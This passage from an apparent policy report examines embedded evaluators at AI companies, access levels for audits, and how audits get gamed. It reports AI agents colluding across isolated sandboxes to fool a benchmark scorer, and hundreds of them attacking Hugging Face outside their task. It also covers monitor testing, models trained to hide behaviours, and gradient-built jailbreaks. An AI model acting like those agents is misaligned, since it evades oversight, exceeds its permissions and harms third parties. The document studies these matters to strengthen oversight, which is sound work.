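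METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Anthropic fixed one of the problems in under 24 hours. This pilot and later reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI found agent activity that monitors didn't cover, misbehaviour they didn't recognise, and isolation that failed. In its account of the pilot, METR doesn't mention testing whether alarms reached staff in time, which is the step where the most is lost in the example above.

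### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened instead.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in the process some discovered they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, many of them about fooling the program that scored the tasks. One agent took charge and handed out hundreds of assignments.

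About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

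Tests of single agents would probably not have predicted this, because it required faulty tasks, a shared network and many agents running at once.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

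The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators had no mandate to judge the company, because the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, whether the planned fixes were adequate, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

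They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had never released. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This ruled out the obvious experiment of changing the conditions slightly to see whether the model would do the same again. The investigators had to request relevant data in OpenAI's infrastructure because they couldn't access it directly, though OpenAI provided more on several occasions and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length.

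Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but couldn't rule out that it had.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. That statement is useful, but readers cannot verify it.

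According to The Decoder, METR has said a fuller investigation would need to include searching the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. Ideally, investigators would also remove parts of that data and test whether the behaviour changed.

### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues list seven things a developer and an evaluator have to settle. The table compares the two early cases with Charnock and colleagues' recommendations.

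| Choice | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour in one incident | At least monitoring, security controls and model alignment |
| Information | Direct testing of monitoring systems | Transcripts, messages and talks with staff | Same access as staff doing similar work |
| Duration | Three weeks, one evaluator | Six days, three evaluators | Continuous |
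| Timing | One-off, by agreement | After the incident | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or changes |
| Terms | METR could publish its wider risk report without approval | No fee; OpenAI could redact non-public information | Agreed beforehand, with editorial control for the evaluator |
| Disclosure | Public report, with some context removed | Detailed public report | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
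| Escalation | No formal route that METR described | Private reports to OpenAI | A named senior employee, then the board |

The recommended scope covers only a company's internal use of AI, but still requires a lot of work. For security controls, evaluators would test whether agents can escape their isolated environments or gain access their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of such an assessment. For alignment, evaluators would examine versions of a model saved during training and judge whether current methods will still work on the models of the next three, six and twelve months.

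Proponents want evaluators to combine documents, engineers' accounts and tests of the running system because each can expose gaps in the others. Documents may show that a company tested its monitors with weak attacks. Engineers know about practices that nobody wrote down, and tests can reveal that both the documents and the engineers are wrong.

Fixed-length visits are easier to plan, but the evaluator may run out of time just as something interesting turns up. A flexible visit could last until the evaluator has enough evidence for each question, although the company may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues favour a permanent presence because companies change their models and monitors so often that findings quickly go out of date.

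Until that is possible, someone has to decide when evaluators visit. If the company decides, it may invite them when it expects good news. A regular schedule avoids this but gives the company time to prepare. Visits triggered by events, such as a jump in a model's abilities, depend on the company reporting those events. Unannounced visits would give the most realistic picture, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

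The terms should also protect evaluators from lawsuits over testing within the agreed scope, and set out how they can ask for more access. Developers could redact sensitive details, but not findings just because they look bad. The evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it seems a poor compromise because readers could easily take a bare announcement of a review as a sign that all was well. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like evaluators to be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

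### The pledges and the minimum conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House proposal that would require developers of the most capable models to have embedded evaluators.

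On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out what they thought such promises should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
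2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company gets a limited time to redact sensitive material.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding would survive them.
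5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of which have since become evaluators at one of these companies. They had an interest in generous terms, but they also knew from experience how such arrangements can fail.

### What the companies have done since

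Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

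OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

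Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI described the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The programme offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each one needs. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

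The limits on talking to staff are probably the most serious. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about safety might well keep quiet.

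Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. That gives Apollo some leverage, since repeated refusals would make OpenAI look bad.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but OpenAI has met the Forum's second condition and clearly not the fifth, the one Altman had promised.

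### Secrets, lawsuits and familiarity

Companies' most obvious worry is that visiting evaluators will learn trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. Other industries have dealt with this for decades. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are examining and have read-only access to its systems. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, go only to agreed points within declared sites, and the state can have someone accompany them.

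Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI companies, along with a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They note that an evaluator under strict enough rules could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival. But a company that escorts evaluators everywhere and keeps their notes can also see what they are investigating, and these restrictions can make it harder for them to find anything embarrassing to the company.

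The legal worry is harder to remove. An evaluator who writes down a failure creates a document that a court may later demand. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessment remains voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators. The company and the evaluator can agree that the evaluator will warn the company of any such demand and ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will mostly have to accept the remaining risk. A law requiring embedded assessment at every developer would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

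Evaluators who spend months in a company's office may also grow close to its staff. US regulators have long faced this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with over $500 billion in assets. Regulators limit the risk by rotating inspectors and by barring certain senior bank examiners for a year from working for a bank they examined.

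Rotating evaluators will be difficult in AI because so few people can do the work, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Charnock et al. suggest instead that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings. This should help to counter bias from friendships with company staff, but it won't help if the evaluators' whole organisation wants to keep the company's goodwill. In a footnote to its report on the break-in, METR admits that its work relies on good relations with developers. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a good sign, but these pressures arose after only six days on site.

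The comparison with nuclear and bank inspectors also overlooks that their strength comes mainly from working for regulators. A plant or bank can't end the arrangement because it disliked a report, whereas METR and Apollo work at these companies by agreement. US meat companies have to stop slaughtering animals for human food if the federal inspector isn't there, but OpenAI could continue training if METR left.

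### Access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another objection in its title. A team working inside the company sounds authoritative even if it has examined very little. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The investigation at OpenAI illustrates the difference. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some the investigators already had. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had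 a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They revised and expanded their report considerably, although their access to OpenAI's offices had stayed much the same.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will test four such claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This gives the team something definite to report, much as set criteria do in a compliance audit. The claims aren't equally easy to test. Finding no attempts in a sample of transcripts can't prove the third, so readers will need to know how many transcripts Apollo examined and who chose them.

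## How access limits what an assessor can conclude

Even a large random sample of transcripts shows only what a model did. Apollo's team would have to change something and run the model again to find out why, and would need the company's logs to check that the sample was complete. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts these kinds of access into a scheme that much of the later literature follows.

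Black-box access lets an assessor choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the assessor read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input), and train it further. Grey-box access is between the two, such as seeing the probability a model gave to each possible answer. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built and uses the system, including training data, code, documents and internal test results, but doesn't by itself let the assessor run tests.

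### What each kind of access adds

White-box access allows stronger attacks. A black-box tester changes a prompt, looks at the answer and guesses again. A tester with white-box access can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search in the direction most likely to cause a failure. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human would think of typing. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on an open model and then trying the prompts on the closed ones.

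Assessors can also search for dangerous capabilities by training the model further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and researchers have almost entirely undone such safeguards by training a model on a few harmful examples. An assessor who does this learns what someone who stole the model's weights could do with them.

Even grey-box access, such as being able to read a model's output probabilities, can save a lot of work. If a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer. A tester who can read the probabilities sees how likely it is immediately.

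White-box access can also help to explain behaviour. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit each user's politics. Even a thousand conversations without pandering wouldn't rule it out in the next one. But if nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have little to base the pandering on. Casper and colleagues present this as stronger evidence than any number of clean conversations, which it is if the search of the activations was good enough. They admit that the methods are imperfect and that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly.

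Outside-the-box access lets an assessor check how the company produced its evidence. If the training data contain the test questions, a high score may reflect memorised answers. If the people who labelled the data came mostly from one group, the assessor knows which biases to look for. Internal test results show what the company has already tested, so the assessor can focus on other areas.

Time matters as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat it as separate from access to the model and information about it. An evaluator with three weeks can debug a test and run it again, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. They propose three access levels:

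| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that is.

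### The case for black-box tests

Companies have reasons to prefer black-box tests. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur, who are academics, argue more carefully that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit, and that auditors should ask for more only when a particular question requires it.

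They argue that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the random numbers used at the start of training. An auditor who finds few women in the training data has reason to suspect bias but hasn't shown any. The same is true of an auditor who finds a problem in the training code. Only a test of the finished model produces evidence about the system people will use. Black-box tests are also cheaper, expose fewer trade secrets, and can be reused when the developer changes the model's design.

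Cen and Alur also give an example of what such tests miss. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An assessor testing the feed might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but one who could read the formula could have asked in 2017 why a reaction counted five times as much as a like.

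The weak point in their argument is the claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company connects the auditor to the same system its customers use.

### When the answer changed with the access

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how often poor data would mislead an auditor. They trained a model to predict reoffending from records of about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. They first used good data to audit the model for racial bias, then repeated the audit with fewer people, missing information or no access to the model's predictions.

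In one case the model put Black people at a disadvantage of 7 percentage points. With samples of 1,000 people, more than 10% of the simulated audits pointed to a bias against white people instead. With 500 people, a quarter did. Dropping minor inputs hardly mattered, but querying the model without one important input could lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. Auditors who couldn't get the predictions had to build their own copy of the model from a description. In this case they needed about 160% more data to get results nearly as reliable as the full audit's.

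More detailed data were not always better, since totals for each group, with a little random noise to protect privacy, gave accurate results when the sample was large. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals of right and wrong decisions by gender to examine the tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. It could not query the model, yet its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. The totals were enough to show a disparity, but the institute had to trust that they were correct and couldn't use them to find a cause.

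For language models, the evidence that deeper access helps is more mixed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and was a black-box tool. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as raw text.

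White-box tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on others they made little difference or lowered it. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often underused a tool or failed to tell useful output from noise.

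This counts against the assumption that white-box access automatically produces better audits, but it doesn't show that public access is enough. The winning "black-box" tool gives the model raw text to continue, which few chat products let users do, so an assessor would still need a developer's help to use it. The agent also only had to spot a behaviour, and inside access has a better record when the task is to explain one. The Northeastern team could test whether pymetrics's way of filling gaps in the data distorted its bias test only because the team had the code.

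### Passing a known test

In 2024, Japanese regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to check how well the company was dealing with scams. According to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents (republished in Carrier Management, 2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

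Meta's spokesman said there was nothing misleading about this, because ads deleted from the library disappear from the platforms too. Deleted ads do disappear from the platforms, and some people in Japan presumably avoided a scam as a result. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge all of Meta's advertising, and once staff had cleaned up the results of those searches, regulators could learn little from them about the rest. The documents show that Meta wanted the ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", and that it added the tactic to a playbook for other countries.

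A company that answers an auditor's queries can do the same with very little effort. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, worked out how few answers it would have to falsify. Suppose the auditor compares the share of two groups that a tool selects and allows a certain gap. Each false answer moves one group's rate by at most one divided by the size of the smaller group, so

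false answers needed ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

If the auditor sends 200 men and 200 women and the gap between them is one percentage point too wide, the company needs only 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers out of 400 to hide the excess. Hiding a six-point excess takes 12, and the false answers don't change anyone's chances of getting a job in either case.

The auditor can plant queries whose true answers are already known, for example from using the product as an ordinary customer. If the company can't recognise these checks, the chance of catching it is

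1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

where m is the number of false answers, n the number of queries and k the number of checks. With 50 checks among 400 queries, the auditor has a 78% chance of detecting 12 false answers but only a 22% chance of detecting two. Small cheats, which are enough for a company that narrowly misses the limit, are the hardest to catch.

Godinot and colleagues therefore suggest having the company answer a larger set of queries, say 4,000, while the auditor uses a cryptographic method to read 400 of the answers without revealing which. By the formula above, a company hiding a six-point excess across the whole set would need about 120 false answers instead of 12. But the company could still use a fairer model than the one it sells to answer all 4,000 queries, and only a comparison with the real product would expose that.

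Auditors seem to need a second source of evidence. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor whose only source is an interface run by the company cannot tell a manipulated pass from an honest one, however many queries the auditor sends. They propose comparing the interface's answers with what ordinary users see. In an experiment on census data, they had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation with 127 such comparisons among 750 queries, even though they had to guess people's gender from their names. The accuracy figures for those guesses need to come from someone other than the company, which could otherwise pass off its manipulation as guessing errors.

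The auditor should also keep some reference data private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that a company that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Outside testers gain credibility by publishing their data, so a sensible compromise is to publish it after the test and use new data for the next one.

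A company can also cheat without falsifying answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists biased samples and fair-looking explanations of unfair decisions, and considers the case of an auditor who colludes with the company. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) describes a platform that replaces harmful posts with variants that do the same damage but get a better score from the auditor's software. The paper proposes giving every variant the score of the worst one, which works in simulations but requires someone to decide which posts are equivalent. A company can also behave honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audits and stricter limits reduce the scope for such changes but don't eliminate it.

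*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a large model can always game a black-box audit with little loss of accuracy, and that regulators therefore need deeper access or some form of mathematical certificate. Auditors would probably benefit most from seeing records of real decisions and running the production code, because they could then check whether the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should work in secure environments where the company can't watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides in this way, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

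An assessor who wants deeper access usually has to tell the company in advance, which gives it time to prepare. A tester who sends résumés through an ordinary customer account sees much less, but the vendor may never know about the test. Even if the developer is honest, the model itself may detect that it is being tested.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much cheating it could have detected. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Unlike the access levels above, the AALs also cover how long the audit lasts, what methods it uses and how independent the auditor is.

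| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
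| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
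| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At the two lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to detect fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may be trying hard to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare this level of audit to verifying an arms control treaty.

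They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, but expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon. On this scale, Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra fell short of even AAL-1. Its four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but that level also involves interviews across the company, which are hard to reconcile with the restrictions on talking to staff.

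One weakness of the scale is that a single number doesn't show whether an assessment was long but narrow or deep but brief. A company could also advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade, when the level describes only how confident the auditor is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-4 that a company is dangerous. Still, the scale makes it harder to pass off three weeks of black-box tests as a full inspection. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

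### One hiring tool, four kinds of evidence

An invented example shows how the kinds of access work together. A vendor sells a tool that screens résumés, and different people examine it in four ways:

| Evidence | Access it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Totals from past decisions | Company records, as totals | The tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women |
| Paired test by outsiders | An ordinary customer account | In 500 pairs of résumés that differed only in the name, it selected only the man in 60 and only the woman in 35 |
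| Internal breakdown | Individual records with age and career history | It selected 18 of the 100 women over 50 with career gaps |
| Replay by a joint team | The code and the same records | With the career-continuity feature removed, it selected 33 of those 100 women |

The totals give an impact ratio of 0.34 ÷ 0.40 = 0.85, above the customary four-fifths mark. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor divides it by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 37%:

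z = (0.40 − 0.34) ÷ √(0.37 × 0.63 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 2.8

If the tool selected both sexes at the same underlying rate, a gap this wide would turn up in only about one in 180 samples. The vendor can truthfully say that the tool clears the four-fifths threshold, and a critic that it selected women significantly less often, because the four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap while the z-test checks whether chance could plausibly explain it.

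The impact ratio of 0.85 is exact for these 2,000 people but much less certain as an estimate for future applicants. Its 95% range is about 0.76 to 0.95, so the long-run ratio could be below four-fifths. New York's rules require a bias audit to report selection rates and impact ratios but not this range, so readers may not see how uncertain the ratio is. The totals also don't show why the gap exists. The men who applied may have had more relevant experience, or the tool may have treated equally qualified women worse.

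The paired test addresses that second possibility. Without the small correction used for GPT-3.5-turbo above, McNemar's test gives

(60 − 35)² ÷ (60 + 35) = 625 ÷ 95 ≈ 6.6

With the correction it is about 6.1, and both figures are well above 3.84. Only the name differed within each pair, so this is good evidence that the name affected decisions in the version the outsiders tested, and that the overall effect disadvantaged women.

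Overall, the tool selected 25 more of the 500 résumés when they carried the man's name, a difference of five percentage points. This is close to the six-point gap in the records, but it doesn't show that names explain nearly all of that gap. The outsiders may have written mostly borderline résumés, where a name can easily change the decision. If most real applicants are clearly strong or clearly weak, names would matter less in practice. The outsiders also can't say how the tool uses names, or whether the same version made the 2,000 decisions.

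If the vendor had given the assessors a special audit interface that deleted names before scoring, they would have found no difference. Running the same pairs through both that interface and a customer account would show that the two score differently.

The internal breakdown lets an assessor find a disparity that could not be found from the totals or the names. The tool selected 18% of the women over 50 with career gaps, compared with about 36% of the other women (322 of 900). The group's selection rate was only 0.45 times the men's rate of 40%. Because the group makes up a tenth of the women, the overall figure hid most of the problem. Company staff might have searched many groups before finding this one, but even if they had looked at 40, the probability of finding a gap this extreme by chance would be under 2%.

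However, this result does not separate the effects of age, sex, career gaps and qualifications. The staff would need to look at men over 50 with gaps and younger women with gaps. If the tool also selected 18% of the men, the women's sex would probably not be the reason. An outsider could have found part of this by adding career gaps to the paired résumés, but would have had to suspect the problem first.

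In the replay, the joint team removed only the career-continuity feature, keeping the same 100 women and the rest of the code, and the number selected rose from 18 to 33. The feature therefore caused a net loss of 15 places among these women in this version of the tool. No one could have established this from the selection records alone.

The team still doesn't know whether the feature is justified. The employer could argue for keeping it if people with unbroken careers perform better in the job, but testing that would require data on how employees performed after they were hired. If the vendor retrained the tool without the feature, the tool might still pick up the same pattern from employment dates. And if the tool always selects a fixed number of people, 15 other applicants lost their places.

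Removing the feature wouldn't eliminate the difference between women and men. If the other 1,900 results stayed the same, the tool would select 355 women, for a ratio of 0.89 and a z of about 2.1, still a larger difference than chance usually produces. Men with career gaps would probably benefit too, which would widen the difference again. The replay also didn't address the tool's response to names. The team ran it on old applications, so no real applicant is better off until the vendor changes the product.

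## Whether companies act on the findings

The vendor in that example now knows that 15 of the 100 women lost a place because of one feature. Before any applicant benefits, someone at the company with the authority to act on the finding has to accept it. Engineers then have to change the tool, and someone has to test the new version for the old fault and for new ones. If the vendor or the assessors publish the result, other companies with similar software can check their own.

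A finding can stall at any of these steps, and who can get it moving again depends on the kind of assessment:

| Step | Outside testing | Internal assessment | Collaborative audit | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The testers decide | Company rules | The contract | The law or standard |
| Acknowledgement | Nobody can compel it, short of a lawsuit | A manager | The contract, if it covers this | A regulator, if the law requires a reply |
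| Fix | A court or regulator, if the product breaks a law | Whoever can stop a release | Usually only the company | A regulator or court; a certifier can refuse a certificate |
| Retest | Testers can repeat the test while the product is public | The company | Assessors usually need another invitation | Often the next scheduled audit |
| Publication | The testers decide | The company, beyond what the law requires | The contract | The law or standard |

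Outside testers can publish when they like but can't make a company respond. Even so, Raji and colleagues credit them with prompting voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of algorithms. Some outsiders may decide that reporting isn't worth the trouble. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, and that the companies' policies often discouraged them.

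A company's own staff can get a fault fixed the same day if the right person agrees, but it isn't always clear who that is. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the leading developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

The contract for a collaborative audit can settle much of this in advance. Pymetrics's contract, for example, gave the company time to fix problems before Wilson's team published. Developers of general-purpose models have wanted more say over publication. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control because they worried about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, but a company that can cut a finding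 from a report no longer has to respond to it publicly. However, Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

A law can require a compliance audit without requiring the company to fix the problems the audit finds, and New York's hiring law is an example. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges that the law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

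### What a retest has to show

Repeating an attack a few times is a poor test of a fix. Suppose red teamers find a jailbreak that works on 5% of tries. The company announces a fix, and the next 20 tries all fail. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of this would still be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a formal procedure for following up adverse findings by independent verification organisations, which would be outside bodies that assess AI systems and answer to an overseer. The company would document what it had changed and why, and send this to both the verifier and the overseer. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the fix had broken anything related. The amount of retesting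 would depend on the case.

The company and the overseer would get the full findings. A business that uses the developer's model would learn how the model performs in that business's setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. The verifiers would also share anonymized lessons about recurring failures.

A developer can currently release a model without such a retest. The UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 but could not properly run the tests needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration," according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer. The safeguards may have worked well, but the public had only OpenAI's assurance that they did. Transformer also complains that companies have no obligation to listen to the institute.

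### The companies that Gender Shades named

Most outside testers have to rely on publicity to get a fault repaired. The best-known evidence that this can work is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which retested the three face analysis services that *Gender Shades* had criticised and tested two that it had not covered, from Amazon and Kairos.

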